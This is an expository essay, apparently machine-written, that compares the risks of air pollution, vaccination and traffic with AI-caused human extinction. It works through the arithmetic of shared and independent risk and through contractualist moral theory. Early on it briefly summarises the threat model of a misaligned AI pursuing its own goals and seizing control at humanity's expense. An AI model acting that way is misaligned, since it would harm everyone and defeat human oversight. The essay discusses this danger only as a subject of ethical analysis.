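# Air pollution, vaccination and traffic compared with the risk of human extinction from AI

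## The four cases and the terms needed to compare them

Almost everything a society does on a large scale kills some people. Governments allow power stations, vaccination programmes and roads because their benefits are large and each of the many people exposed faces only a small risk of death. Some researchers and company heads now say that artificial intelligence (AI) could kill every human being. Comparing that risk with the familiar ones can help show whether the reasons for tolerating polluted air, vaccine reactions and road deaths also apply to AI. If they do not, AI may warrant more precaution, which means restricting or delaying an activity, and forgoing its benefits, before anyone has proven its danger.

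### Four activities that put lives at risk

Air pollution mostly harms people other than those who gain from the source. A factory's owners and customers benefit from its output, while its smoke drifts over people who may never buy anything from it. *State of Global Air* (2025), a report by the Health Effects Institute, a research organisation in Boston, attributes 7.9 million deaths in 2023 to air pollution, about one in eight worldwide. It attributes 4.9 million of these to fine particles in outdoor air, 470,000 to ozone, and 2.8 million to household air pollution. The household pollution is chiefly smoke from cooking and heating fires, which the people using the fires also breathe. The three figures add up to slightly more than the total, presumably because some deaths are counted in two categories. Low- and middle-income countries have 90% of the deaths, and the institute estimates that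 their death rates are five to ten times those of high-income countries.

A vaccine harms a few of the people it is meant to protect. A health service offers doses to healthy people, who lower their risk from the disease and take on a much smaller risk of a fatal reaction. The same person bears the risk and receives the benefit, unlike someone who lives downwind of a power station. The exchange is favourable when judged in advance, but someone who dies of a reaction would in most cases have lived without the dose, and a person who is unlikely to catch the disease gains little in return for the risk. Where a vaccine slows the spread of an infection, it also protects unvaccinated people.

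A higher speed limit saves road users time but kills some of them, along with some bystanders. Raising a limit from 100 to 110 kilometres an hour saves a driver about five and a half minutes on every 100 kilometres driven at the limit. It also adds 21% to the energy the car carries into a crash, because that energy grows with the square of the speed. Drivers as a group save the time and face most of the danger, but pedestrians and cyclists are also put at risk and save little time. Drivers who prefer to go slowly still have to share the road with faster ones.

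Human extinction caused by AI would kill everyone alive. *The economics of human extinction* (2026), a lecture by the economist and politician Andrew Leigh published by the Australian Treasury, defines extinction as the complete loss of the species, with no survivors and no recovery. The usual argument for taking the danger seriously, set out in Häggström's *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything* (2025), is that people may soon build a machine far better than humans at whatever it takes to gain control of the world, and that unless its makers align its goals with human interests, it may pursue other goals at humanity's expense. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reports that leading AI researchers put the odds of an AI catastrophe at 10%, 20% and sometimes far higher. Those odds may include catastrophes short of extinction, though, and whether such a catastrophe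 would lead to extinction is disputed. In *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, Michael Vermeer, a scientist at the RAND Corporation, a research institute, says his team started from the hypothesis that humans are too adaptable, too numerous and too dispersed for AI to kill them all.

People on both sides of the AI debate use everyday risks to make their case. Il Foglio's sceptical analysis, *Why we won’t die buried under a mountain of AI-generated paper clips* (2026), opens with the Duckworth scale, an index of how likely various activities are to kill a person. Häggström, who wants AI companies to hold back, compares them to a taxi driver who proposes to jump a bridge that is opening, with a family in the back.

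### Individual risk, expected deaths and the value of a statistical life

Individual risk is the probability that one given person dies from an act, a policy or a whole practice. A figure for it is useless until one knows which of the three it refers to and over what period. One vaccine dose is an act, a change of speed limit is a policy, and burning fuel is a practice. Take the 7.9 million deaths from polluted air. With about eight billion people alive, the average individual risk from the whole practice comes to roughly 1 in 1,000 for the year 2023. Over a lifetime it would be nearer 1 in 8, if the present share of deaths held steady. Both numbers describe the same air, and a writer who set the yearly one beside a lifetime estimate for AI would make pollution look over a hundred times safer than it is. (The average also hides the gap between rich and poor countries.)

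Expected deaths are the number of people exposed multiplied by the individual risk. If 10 million people each face a risk of 1 in 100,000, the expected number of deaths is 100. If the risk differs from person to person, expected deaths are the sum of the individual risks.

A statistical death is one of a number of deaths that someone can predict without knowing in advance who will die. A crash report or diagnosis often identifies the people killed by traffic or vaccines afterwards, but most people killed by air pollution are never identified. The Health Effects Institute attributes about half of all deaths from chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, a lung disease, to polluted air, but doctors cannot tell from the death certificates which deaths it caused.

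Governments compare such deaths with money using the value of a statistical life, which is the amount people pay, or governments count, for reducing many small risks that together add up to one expected death. The Australian Treasury lecture uses the example of a 1-in-1,000 chance of death. The implied value of a statistical life is about 1,000 times what people will pay to remove that chance. If each of 1,000 people would pay $5,000, together they would pay $5 million, which would save one of them on average. The $5 million is not the price of a particular person's life, and hardly anyone would accept certain death in return for it. Because the figure comes from small risks, it is a less reliable guide to large ones.

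### Eight billion people at one in a million

The risks also differ in whether people die separately or together. A diffuse risk gives each of many people a small, largely independent chance of dying, so some deaths are almost certain but nobody knows in advance who will die. "Independent" means that one person's death doesn't change the next person's chances. With a shared risk, either everyone dies or no one does, so each person's chance of dying equals the probability of the catastrophe.

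Suppose that eight billion people each face a one-in-a-million risk of death. The expected number of deaths is 8,000,000,000 × 0.000001 = 8,000. The Open University's *Communicating risk* compares a one-in-a-million chance to about 30 seconds in a year.

If the risks are independent, about 8,000 people die. The standard deviation is about 89, so the number of deaths would fall between roughly 7,800 and 8,200 about 95 times in 100. At least one death is practically certain. Each person survives with probability 0.999999, so the probability that all eight billion survive is 0.999999 multiplied by itself eight billion times. That is about e⁻⁸⁰⁰⁰, a decimal with more than 3,400 zeros before the first nonzero digit.

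If the risk is shared, there is a one-in-a-million chance that all eight billion people die, and otherwise nobody does. The expected number of deaths is still 8,000, although that outcome cannot happen. The standard deviation is about eight million deaths.

Individual risk and expected deaths are the same in both versions, so an official who multiplies expected deaths by $5 million gets $40 billion either way. Häggström also calculates 8,000 expected deaths for an AI model with a one-in-a-million chance of killing everyone. He gives the number serious weight but does not treat it as decisive, because decision theorists still disagree about whether to multiply a tiny probability by a vast loss. Some moral theories, such as contractualism, do not add up deaths at all. Rethink Priorities' *If contractualism, then AMF* describes contractualism as the view that an act is wrong when one cannot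 justify it to others, and that we should compare one person's claim only with another individual's claim, never with the total claims of a group.

Real risks can lie between the two versions. A contaminated batch of vaccine or a multiple collision kills several people through one cause, which makes their deaths correlated. Write N for the number of people, p for the individual risk and ρ for the correlation between any two people's deaths, where 0 means independence and 1 means that they live or die together. The variance of the death toll (the square of the standard deviation) is then

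Np(1 − p) × [1 + (N − 1)ρ].

With eight billion people, even a tiny correlation ρ matters. If ρ is one in a million, the standard deviation of the death toll rises from 89 to about 8,000, as large as the expected toll. An AI disaster that killed half of humanity would also lie between independent and fully shared risk, though much closer to fully shared. The survivors could rebuild, and each person's risk of dying would be half the probability of the disaster instead of equal to it, as it is with extinction.

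### Large risks and shared risks

"Concentrated risk" can mean a large individual risk or a shared one. If 80,000 people each face a one-in-ten chance of death, the expected number of deaths is 8,000, the same as if eight billion people each faced a one-in-a-million chance, but each of the 80,000 is in far more danger. A risk is shared when the deaths happen all together or not at all. A risk can be large for each individual without being shared, or shared without being large, as the four combinations for a population of eight billion show.

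| Individual risk | Independent deaths | Everyone dies or no one does |
|---|---|---|
| One in a million | About 8,000 deaths, almost certainly | One chance in a million that all die |
| One in ten | About 800 million deaths, almost certainly | One chance in ten that all die |

A single vaccine dose belongs near the top left. If the researchers who speak of 10% are right, and if they mean extinction, AI belongs at the bottom right, because its risk to each person is much higher than the vaccine's and everyone would die together. An objection to AI may rest on either difference. Someone who thinks a 10% risk is too much to impose on any person would object just as strongly to the 800 million separate deaths. Someone who thinks the end of humanity is worse than the sum of the individual deaths has a reason to worry even if the researchers' odds are wildly exaggerated and the real risk is one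 in a million.

It is easy to confuse the probability of an event with the risk to an individual. To aid understanding, the Open University says that a British nuclear power station is about as likely to have a radiation release that kills 100 people as a person is to die from cycling ten miles on British roads. The probabilities may well match, but the first is the chance that an event happens and the second is the chance that a particular person dies. The release would kill 100 people rather than one, and any given member of the public is much less likely to be among them than the release is to happen. The probability of an event equals the individual risk only if the event would kill everyone.

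Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) makes a related distinction. Its guidance *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* reserves the term "societal risk" for concern about many deaths in a single event. This is broader than shared risk because it covers train crashes, which most of the population survives, as well as far worse events.

### Features on which the cases differ

Six features of a risk bear on the comparison:

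- the size of the individual risk;
- whether the deaths are independent;
- who gains from the activity;
- whether people consent to the risk and can opt out of it;
- how well anyone has measured the probability;
- whether a society can correct a mistake or compensate for it.

Several of them also shape how people judge danger. Research that the HSE summarises found that people care how well they understand the process behind a man-made hazard, how fairly the risk is distributed, how much they control their exposure and whether they chose to take the risk. In *AI could possibly end humanity but how are humans supposed to process that?*, the risk analyst James Hammitt tells Broad and Metz that AI frightens people because they neither understand it nor feel in control of it, whereas they tolerate driving because they do it every day. That explains the fear but doesn't settle whether the fear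 is out of proportion, since a risk can be both unfamiliar and large.

The four cases differ in whether the people who bear the risk also benefit. Vaccinated people usually do, while people living near a factory chimney may gain little from the factory, and speed limits fall somewhere in between. AI is harder to place because its makers and users benefit now and everyone might benefit later, but extinction would also kill people who never used it.

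Consent separates the cases differently. Where vaccination is voluntary, people can refuse the dose. They can reduce their risk from traffic by driving less, although this does little to protect them as pedestrians. But they have to breathe the air around them, and they cannot opt out of a risk to the whole species. This lack of consent does not show that imposing such risks is always wrong, because, as Häggström acknowledges, giving every affected person a veto would in effect forbid all projects that affect many people. Regulators do not require unanimous consent. The HSE calls a risk "tolerable" when society as a whole is willing to live with it for its benefits and trusts that someone is controlling it properly, even if some individuals disagree.

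Of the four risks, AI's is the hardest to measure. Researchers can count crashes before and after a speed limit changes, follow people who took a vaccine, and compare death rates in cleaner and dirtier air. There are no earlier human extinctions to count, and Häggström, who himself puts the present risk in double-digit percentages, says that no reliable probabilities exist for the release of new AI models. Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid* criticizes the whole practice of putting seemingly precise figures on AI catastrophe. Poor measurement can also mean that individual risks are no longer independent. If a new vaccine might kill either one recipient in a million or one in 10,000, and nobody yet knows which, learning that the higher rate is correct would raise the estimated risk for all recipients at once, even though each reaction occurs separately.

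A bad surprise of that kind leaves people who can respond to it. A government can withdraw a vaccine, restore the old speed limit, tighten an emissions rule and compensate the families of the dead, though not the dead themselves. The Australian Treasury lecture makes the same point about economics, which mostly deals with mistakes that people can repair, as when a government repeals a bad policy or a country rebuilds after a war. After extinction, no later generation could repair the mistake.

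## Moral theory: when a small risk to each of many people can be justified

One way to justify a vaccine, a road or a power station is to show that its total benefits outweigh its total harms, including deaths. Many philosophers object that this method allows minutes saved by millions of people to outweigh one person's death, even though none of them gains anything close to what that person loses. But these philosophers also drive and have their children vaccinated, so they need another explanation of why such activities are permissible. The most developed explanation comes from contractualism, which works well for most vaccines, less well for traffic, and badly for polluted air.

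### Contractualism and the ban on aggregation

The American philosopher T. M. Scanlon set out contractualism most fully in his book *What We Owe to Each Other*. On his view, an act is wrong if it breaks principles that no one could reasonably reject. Endörfer explains in *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions* (2025) that two rules determine which rejections are reasonable. First, people may object only for personal reasons, such as what a principle would do to their own lives, so nobody can object on behalf of a group or of society's total welfare. Second, it is unreasonable for someone to reject a principle because it burdens them when every alternative would burden someone else far more.

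The strength of a person's complaint against a principle is how much they stand to lose under it compared with the alternative. Under Scanlon's rules, we find the strongest complaint against each principle and adopt the principle whose strongest complaint is weakest. The number of people who share a complaint matters only for breaking a tie between complaints of equal strength. Scanlon rules out aggregation, which is adding up different people's losses so that many small ones outweigh a large one.

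Scanlon's best-known example is the Transmitter Room, which Steuwer (2021) retells in *Contractualism, Complaints, and Risk*. Jones has had an accident in a television transmitter room and is getting extremely painful electric shocks. His colleagues can save him only by interrupting the broadcast of a World Cup football match for about fifteen minutes, which would upset millions of viewers. If they wait until the match ends, he will be in severe pain for an hour but will have no permanent injury. Anyone who adds up the viewers' annoyance must accept that, if the audience is large enough, his colleagues should wait. Scanlon says that they must rescue him however many people are watching, because no single viewer's loss is comparable to an hour of electric shocks.

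Scanlon also thinks a broadcaster may build new transmission towers to improve the picture, although some workers will probably suffer injuries as bad as Jones's. As Fried (2015) reports in *Can Contractualism Save Us From Aggregation?*, he requires the workers' consent and adequate precautions by the builders. Still, the viewers' pleasure, which is too trivial to justify an hour of pain for Jones, is apparently important enough to justify equal pain for a worker. A contractualist who wants to permit roads and vaccines has to explain the difference.

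### If the eventual victim has a full complaint

Whether such a risk can be justified depends largely on when we measure people's complaints against it. Ex post contractualists measure complaints by outcomes, as if each person could look ahead and see what would happen to them. In an example of Fried's, a flu vaccine kills one recipient in a million, and a health service plans to give it to 10 million people. The expected number of deaths is ten, so somebody will almost certainly die. Sophia Reibetanz, in a passage that Endörfer quotes, argues that such a person's complaint has "the full magnitude of the harm" even though we cannot identify the person in advance.

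A full complaint against death defeats any complaint about something smaller. If the vaccine prevents a disease that also kills, the people the disease would have killed have equally strong complaints, and Scanlon's tie-break then favours saving the larger number. If the disease is unpleasant but never fatal, no one who would catch it has as strong a complaint as the person who dies of a reaction to the vaccine, so the health service must not give the vaccine. Roads are harder to justify than vaccines, since most of what drivers would lose without them is time and convenience.

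Elizabeth Ashford argues against Scanlon that people would find it extremely burdensome to avoid every act that carries a remote risk for someone who does not benefit. Fried goes further and says that virtually any action could be vetoed by someone, a result that the philosopher John Broome called "moral gridlock".

Endörfer thinks the critics overstate this. An ex post contractualist can ignore the danger of sitting opposite a clumsy person with a steak knife, because nobody foresees an injury. He counts a harm as foreseeable when each of n people has roughly a 1-in-n chance of suffering it, which he treats as equivalent to near certainty that at least one person will be harmed. But if the risks are independent, they give one expected victim and only about a 63% chance that anyone is harmed. The difference hardly matters for a national road network or a country's power stations, where harm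 is easily foreseeable by either test.

### Measuring complaints by prospects

Ex ante contractualists measure complaints by each person's prospects before anyone knows the outcome. James (2012), in *Contractualism's (Not So) Slippery Slope*, presents the choice between the two views as a dilemma. If contractualists go by outcomes, they can justify very little public policy, and if they go by prospects, it becomes unclear how their advice differs from ordinary cost-benefit analysis. He recommends going by prospects. For a proposed speed limit the reasoning would run like this:

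1. Take the proposal and its alternatives, say a limit of 110 kilometres an hour and a limit of 100.
2. For each person, list what might happen under each limit and how likely it is, given what people can know beforehand.
3. Multiply each of that person's possible gains and losses by its probability, and add up the results for that person alone.
4. Find the person with the strongest complaint against each limit, and choose the limit whose strongest complaint is weaker.

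The method adds only within each person's life, so it respects the ban on aggregation. It also explains the case of the transmission towers. Each worker has only a small chance of injury when the broadcaster decides to build, whereas Jones's pain is certain when his colleagues must decide whether to help him.

The size of each person's risk depends on whether we are judging a single act or a pattern of many acts. James remarks that a driver going to the shop may be able to ignore the tiny chance of killing someone, while a regulator who sees the pattern over thousands of trips may have to act on the risk. James Lenman, another contractualist, likewise allows a person to go for a drive because the risk is minuscule but holds a government to a stricter standard when it sets speed limits. Fried objects that "one in a million" and "ten deaths among 10 million people" describe the same acts, so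 it is arbitrary to judge them differently.

She is right if the regulator's larger number is the death toll, because that number comes from adding up different people's risks. But it could also be the risk that one person runs from everybody's driving over a year or a lifetime. That risk is much larger than the risk from a single trip, and a contractualist can take it into account without adding up different people's risks. The regulator should therefore use the individual risk from the whole practice, or from the whole effect of a policy, rather than excuse each journey separately.

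### Frick's vaccination cases

In *Contractualism and social risk*, Frick (2015) gives the most detailed defence of the ex ante view. His central example, which Suikkanen (2019) sets out in *Ex Ante and Ex Post Contractualism*, concerns one million young children who will all die of a virus unless someone acts. Only one type of vaccine can be produced, and every child will get it. Frick compares three vaccines in two separate choices. The names in the table are only labels.

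| Vaccine | What it does | What anyone knows about the victims |
|---|---|---|
| Partial | Saves every child, but the virus paralyses one leg for life | Every child is affected |
| Risky | Gives each child a 999-in-1,000 chance of surviving unharmed and a 1-in-1,000 chance of no protection at all | Nobody knows who will die |
| Selective | Leaves 999,000 children unharmed and fails for 1,000 because of their genes | The 1,000 are known by name |

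The choice between the partial and the selective vaccine involves no uncertainty, so both kinds of contractualist agree that we must produce the partial vaccine. A named child who will die has a far stronger complaint than a child who will walk on crutches, even though, as Rüger (2018) points out in *On Ex Ante Contractualism*, the child who dies loses a life with one paralysed leg, which is slightly less than a life in full health.

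Contractualists disagree about whether to choose the partial or the risky vaccine. The risky one will fail to save about 1,000 children, the same number as the selective vaccine, though it will not kill anyone itself. An ex post contractualist gives the children who die a full complaint and again chooses the partial vaccine. Frick discounts each child's complaint against death to a thousandth, which makes it weaker than the complaint against certain paralysis. He therefore chooses the risky vaccine, and most readers probably agree with him.

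Frick's main argument divides the large choice into a separate choice for each child. In Frick's judgement, escaping certain paralysis in one leg is worth a 1-in-1,000 risk of death, so someone who cares only about one child, Clara, should choose the risky vaccine for her. The same reasoning applies to each of a million children, and treating them all in one programme does not change any child's prospects. If each choice can be justified to the child concerned, the whole programme can be justified to every child, including those who will die, because the people in charge can tell each child that they did what was best for that child given what they knew.

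Rüger, who goes on to reject the argument, illustrates it by giving a life in full health a value of 10, a life with one paralysed leg 8, and death 0. The risky vaccine is then worth 0.999 × 10 = 9.99 to each child, and the partial one is worth 8. A child gains in expectation from the risky vaccine as long as the risk of death is below 20%, the break-even risk. By this reasoning the health service should prefer the risky vaccine even if it failed for 19% of the children and 190,000 of them died. Few people would accept that, which suggests either that a paralysed leg reduces the value of a life by much less than a fifth, or that it is wrong to consider only each child's prospects. If life with a paralysed leg has a value of 9.9, the break-even risk falls to 1%.

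Either way, the argument limits the risk to each child but not the total number of deaths. The decomposition also gives no reason to treat separate risks differently from a shared one. Frick stipulates that the children's outcomes are independent, but Clara's prospects would be the same if one manufacturing fault had a 1-in-1,000 chance of making every dose useless.

### Vaccines, traffic and polluted air

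Frick's reasoning suits a vaccine that improves the prospects of everyone who takes it. In his example the vaccine fails to save some children, whereas a fatal reaction to a vaccine kills a child who might have stayed well, and some people regard killing as worse than failing to save. From the child's point of view, though, both cases involve a small chance of death in return for protection from something worse or much more likely. The reasoning does not apply to a person who is very unlikely to catch the disease or to suffer much from it. If such a person takes the dose mainly to protect other people, it has to be justified by what people owe one another, not by that person's own interest.

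Traffic depends more heavily on that kind of mutual obligation. Where people drive similar amounts and follow the same rules, each person accepts some risk from others in return for the freedom to create a similar risk, and the decomposition works person by person. Someone who drives drunk imposes more risk on others than he accepts from them. The rules must also protect those who might be hurt. Fried reports Lenman's view that a person can complain if a driver does not take "reasonable precaution" against harming him.

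An example by the philosopher Frances Kamm, also from Fried, shows how such an exchange can favour everybody. A town lets its ambulances speed, knowing that they will save five more patients for every pedestrian they kill. Kamm approves of the policy because it improves people's chances of survival before anyone knows who will be the patient and who the pedestrian. But a healthy young man who lives beside the hospital may face a greater risk from the ambulances than from a heart attack. A child who walks to school is in a similar position when the speed limit rises by ten kilometres an hour. She benefits from roads, because her food arrives by lorry, but she gains little from the faster traffic. A lower limit near the school would address much of her complaint.

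Air pollution often harms one group while benefiting another. Fried argues that when chances of gain and loss are evenly spread, the policy with the best prospects for each person is roughly the policy with the best total, so ex ante contractualism leads back to aggregation. She thinks uneven cases are exceptions for bodily harm, since we seldom know whose chances differ from the average. But with air pollution we often do know, because people can see that they live near a chimney, and polluted air is known to be far deadlier in poor countries than in rich ones. Where one group gets the electricity and another gets the smoke, we cannot justify the power station to the second group by saying it was a good bet for them.

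A one-sided risk may still be permissible if it is small enough. Endörfer discusses a case in which people who never fly live under flight paths and face a one-in-a-million lifetime chance of severe injury from falling debris. On the ex ante view, air travel may continue because the passengers' loss if it stopped would be greater than this risk. Polluted air is far more dangerous. On the Health Effects Institute's figures, the average lifetime risk of dying from it would be about 1 in 12, even excluding household smoke, if its present share of deaths held steady. That is the risk from the whole practice, and one more factory adds very little to it. But regulators who approve factories one at a time because each adds very little make the mistake that James warns of with trips to the shop.

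Some burning of fuel may still be justified. The people who breathe the smoke may depend on the hospitals, jobs or cheap fertiliser that the fuel makes possible, and stopping suddenly could harm them more than anyone. Their complaint is against pollution that brings them little benefit and that others could reduce at modest cost.

### Whether it matters that the victims are unknown

Ex ante contractualists treat a death differently depending on whether anyone knows who will die. Rüger shows how odd this can be with a variation on Frick's selective vaccine case. Suppose that doctors have tested all one million children and found 1,000 for whom the vaccine will fail, but a computer fault destroys the results before anyone reads the names. As far as anyone knows, each child now has a 1-in-1,000 chance of dying. Ex ante contractualists would forbid the vaccine before the fault but permit it afterwards,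 although it would fail for the same children in both cases.

In Rüger's most vivid case, a villain holds 26 hostages in glass boxes and makes you choose where he shoots. If he shoots at the one box made of ordinary glass, he will kill the person inside. If he shoots at the other 25, their heavy glass will stop the bullets but disfigure the people inside, leaving each with a life worth 9.5 out of 10. If you refuse to choose, he kills everyone. If you can see that Zeta is in the ordinary box, every contractualist would tell you to spare her. But if the boxes are opaque and no one knows who is in which, each hostage's expected value is 9.62 if he shoots at the single box and 9.52 if he shoots at the others. An ex ante contractualist must then let the person in the ordinary box die to protect 25 people from a much smaller injury. Rüger thinks contractualism was supposed to prevent this sort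 of trade.

An ex ante contractualist can reply that all 26 hostages, Zeta included, would ask for the single shot if anyone could consult them. Frick describes this as counting the numbers without aggregating. The reply is good because it is strange to protect people from a risk that every one of them wants to take. But Rüger's example raises the practical worry that the view seems to reward ignorance. An agency that never finds out which people are especially sensitive to smoke can go on treating everyone's complaint as small. Frick discusses a similar case, in which a test exists but is very expensive, and answers that we must spend what we can reasonably be expected to spend on finding out. By that standard, the people at risk can complain about an agency that could have found out cheaply and didn't.

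Kamm's ambulance case raises the same difficulty. The town could also bind its drivers in advance not to brake for a pedestrian when braking would kill the five patients inside. That policy too would improve everyone's prospects, but Kamm forbids it because, by the time a driver must choose, the pedestrian has no interest in taking the risk. Lenman agrees that a policy must be acceptable to every person at every time. Fried finds this arbitrary, because no harm is ever quite certain beforehand (even a loaded gun can misfire), and she does not see why a general principle should depend on how much we happen to know when we apply it.

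The same preference for known victims affects how we divide money between rescue and prevention. In another of Frick's cases, which Rüger describes, a trapped miner will die without an expensive rescue. The same money could reduce the risk of a fatal accident for 100 other miners from 3% to 1% each, which would save two lives on average. Frick would rescue the trapped man, because his complaint against certain death is stronger than any other miner's complaint about an extra risk of two percentage points. If there were 1,000 other miners, prevention would save 20 lives on average, and Frick himself thinks contractualism "goes too far" in still favoring the rescue. He would also consider the total loss of life as a separate concern.

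That concession matters for air pollution, where rescuing a few identified patients may compete with cleaner air for millions. It also weakens Frick's case against ex post contractualists. As Rüger observes, they could use the same exception to choose the risky vaccine, because a million paralysed legs are worse overall than 1,000 deaths. Once either side judges policies by their total effects when those are large enough, contractualism alone no longer determines whether the largest policies are justified. Fried then has grounds for her claim that risk cannot be regulated without trading some people's losses against other people's gains.

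A less damaging objection comes from Scanlon, who originally rejected the ex ante view because it seemed to permit a lottery that forced a few people into painful medical experiments for the benefit of all. James replies that people's interest in controlling their own bodies counts against such a lottery, whatever the odds. Scanlon has since adopted the ex ante view, crediting an early version of Frick's article.

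Reibetanz's example is harder to dismiss. A hundred labourers are about to till a field that contains one unexploded mine, and the only person who can remove it will catch pneumonia if she does. The mine is certain to injure one of them ten times as badly as the pneumonia would hurt her. Each labourer's complaint, at 1% of a tenfold harm, is only a tenth of hers, so the ex ante view permits her to leave the mine in place. James treats this as a case of rescue, in which the labourers' claims to be helped are not discounted by each one's chance of injury. That gives the right answer but gives up some of the discounting on which the ex ante view relies.

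### Mixed views

Steuwer proposes a compromise in which a low chance of harm weakens a person's complaint only if the outcome is still undetermined, not merely unknown. He borrows his cases from Michael Otsuka. A government must deal with a deadly comet and can either cause a man in Florida to lose a leg or release dust over California, where it will kill the one resident out of 40 million who has a certain genetic predisposition. Each Californian's risk seems negligible, but the person with the predisposition already exists and is certain to die if the dust is released, so Steuwer does not discount that person's complaint. In the next case, a giant roulette wheel picks the victim from among the Californians truly at random. Nobody's fate is settled before the wheel spins, so Steuwer discounts everyone's complaint and allows the government to use the wheel. Otsuka thinks the government should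 spare the Californian in both cases.

On Steuwer's view, the strength of a person's complaint against a vaccine would depend on why it kills. People with an inherited trait that makes the vaccine fatal have full complaints, even if no test can yet detect the trait, whereas people who will die in truly random crashes have only small ones. Taken strictly, this could forbid a very good vaccine, because the full complaint of one predisposed child would outweigh the discounted complaints of thousands whom the disease might strike at random. The view also requires real randomness in the world, and Rüger doubts that objective chances of that kind exist. If they don't, everyone's fate is settled in advance and the gridlock returns.

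Suikkanen defends a "risk-acknowledging" version of ex post contractualism, in which people object to a principle based on how it has actually affected them, counting both the harms they suffered and the risks they had to live under. He argues that this avoids the objections to both of the older views. People who live for decades beside a dangerous plant have a grievance even if they die of old age, and his view accounts for this where the older ones don't. But it can justify Frick's risky vaccine only if a risk counts for a good deal compared with a death.

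### Compensation as a condition

Even an ex post contractualist can permit an activity if the person it harms ends up no worse off. Endörfer uses this idea to defend air travel. Jeb, an Amish farmer who never flies, loses an arm when debris falls on his field. He is one of 10 million people under the flight paths, each with a one-in-a-million lifetime risk, so about ten such accidents were expected. If Jeb receives $500,000 and that fully makes up for the injury, his complaint is no longer strong enough to stop everyone else from flying.

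Endörfer then uses the example to argue against the ex ante view. Instead of paying $500,000 to each victim, the airlines could pay 50 cents to every person under the flight paths and nothing more to those who are hit. Both schemes cost $5 million on average and have the same expected value for each person. A risk-neutral person has no reason to reject the 50 cents, and would prefer this scheme if it paid a dollar. But Endörfer finds it callous to tell a man who has lost his arm that the dollar he already received is his compensation.

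Ex ante contractualists can reply that people have a general duty to help the injured, whatever the injured were paid beforehand. Endörfer answers that a duty generous enough to give Jeb the equivalent of $500,000 would also remove the ex post objection to flying, and that emergency treatment alone would still leave him far worse off than he needs to be. Ex ante contractualists can also reply that people are averse to risk and would rather have insurance. Endörfer thinks a larger payment in advance, perhaps $10,000, would overcome this. But the airlines would then owe $100 billion instead of about $5 million. Split among 100 million passengers, that is $1,000 each, which gives every passenger a serious complaint of their own. Endörfer's reply works only if people are so slightly averse to risk that a dollar or two is enough.

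Compensation can do less for people who die than for people who lose an arm. Endörfer takes his standard of full compensation from Robert Nozick, who requires that the victim be no worse off than if the harmful act had never taken place. No payment can meet that standard for someone who has died. A government can support the family of a child killed by a vaccine or a pedestrian killed by a car, because it often knows who they are. It usually cannot do this for air pollution, because nobody knows which deaths the pollution caused. Only a payment to everybody who breathes the air, made before anyone falls ill, would reliably reach the victims.

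## Moral theory and welfare economics: risks that kill everyone or no one

Contractualists developed their views on risk by considering vaccines, roads and transmission towers, where people mostly die separately. When a risk would kill everyone or no one, an ex ante contractualist judges it exactly as if the deaths were separate, and an ex post contractualist may even find it easier to justify. Economists who study public safety have found a similar difficulty, because the fairest way to share a risk can also be the most likely to end in catastrophe.

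### One person's prospects

In the earlier example, eight billion people each face a one-in-a-million risk of death, either independently or all together. An ex ante contractualist treats the two cases alike, because each person's prospects are the same in both. Each person's complaint is tiny, and a modest benefit to that person would outweigh it.

Suppose that AI has a 5% chance of causing human extinction, a figure often quoted from surveys of AI researchers. Each person's complaint is then 50,000 times as strong as before, only because the risk is larger. If AI were instead certain to kill 400 million people, a random one in twenty of those alive, each person's complaint before the victims were picked would be the same as in the extinction case.

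The factor of 50,000 can be misleading because 5% is an estimate for a whole practice over many years, while one in a million is closer to the risk from a single act, such as taking a dose of vaccine. The risks of other whole practices are much closer to that of AI. The average lifetime risk of dying from polluted air is roughly 1 in 12, which is higher than 5%, although many of those deaths come late in life and take fewer years from the victim than extinction would take from a typical person. Anyone who objects to AI on ex ante grounds should therefore be seriously worried about polluted air too.

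An ex ante contractualist would also permit the risk of extinction if AI offered each person a benefit that outweighed a 5% chance of death. The end of the species does not strengthen anyone's objection, because Scanlon lets people object only on their own behalf.

### When the victims' complaints depend on the odds

Using the ex post view protects people who can be overlooked on the ex ante view. In *Longtermism and the Complaints of Future People*, the philosopher Emma Curran imagines a million people, exactly one of whom will die of a disease unless they all take a pill that causes nausea. Each would rather run a one-in-a-million risk of death than feel sick, so on the ex ante view nobody can complain if the doctors withhold the pill. On the ex post view, the person who will die can complain, because without the pill their death is certain.

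Curran's *Longtermism and aggregation* (2025) argues that ex post contractualists should often object less to a risk that could kill everybody than to other risks, although their focus on who ends up dead might suggest the opposite. The paper argues against longtermism, the view that we should often give priority to improving the far future, but its main example concerns people in a single country.

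A philanthropist called Arthur can either pay for a treatment that is almost certain to save ten patients who will otherwise die, or fund research into AI safety. A country of 100 million people faces a one-in-a-million risk of a fatal AI catastrophe during their lifetimes, and his donation to the research would halve that risk. If Arthur multiplies the risk by the population, the research looks better, because it would reduce expected deaths from 100 to 50, saving 40 more lives in expectation than the treatment.

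On the ex ante view, Arthur should still treat the patients, because each of them stands to lose a whole life and each citizen only five ten-millionths of one. On the ex post view, the answer depends on whether the citizens would die together. Curran discounts every complaint by how much Arthur's choice changes the probability of the harm. We can illustrate this by numbering the people who die and asking what the research would do for the 75th.

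If the risks are independent, the research lowers the probability that there will be a 75th victim from over 99% to under 1%. This person, whoever it is, therefore has a nearly full complaint against Arthur if he treats the patients instead. About 50 people have a complaint that strong or close to it, and they outnumber the ten patients. If the risk is shared, there is a 75th victim only if all 100 million people die, and the research lowers the probability of that by five in ten million. The same is true of the first victim and the last. Discounted by probability, the complaints add up to 50 in both versions, but in the shared version they are 100 million tiny complaints, which a contractualist is not allowed to add together.

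Curran defends the difference by asking what Arthur could tell the ten patients. If the risks were independent, he could say that he expected to save 50 other people. He could not say this if the risk were shared, because no possible outcome involves 50 deaths and he is almost certain that the research would save nobody.

The same method gives the following complaints for a population of eight billion, where 1 stands for a complaint against certain death.

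| Risk to each person | Ex ante | Ex post, discounted | Ex post, not discounted |
|---|---|---|---|
| One in a million, independent | 0.000001 for everyone | Close to 1 for about 8,000 people | 1 for whoever dies |
| One in a million, shared | 0.000001 for everyone | 0.000001 for everyone | 1 for everyone |
| 5%, shared | 0.05 for everyone | 0.05 for everyone | 1 for everyone |

If we discount ex post complaints by the probability that anyone will have them, the complaint against a flu vaccine that will kill ten of its 10 million recipients is stronger than the complaint against an AI system with a 5% chance of killing everyone. An ex ante contractualist considers the complaint against the AI system stronger.

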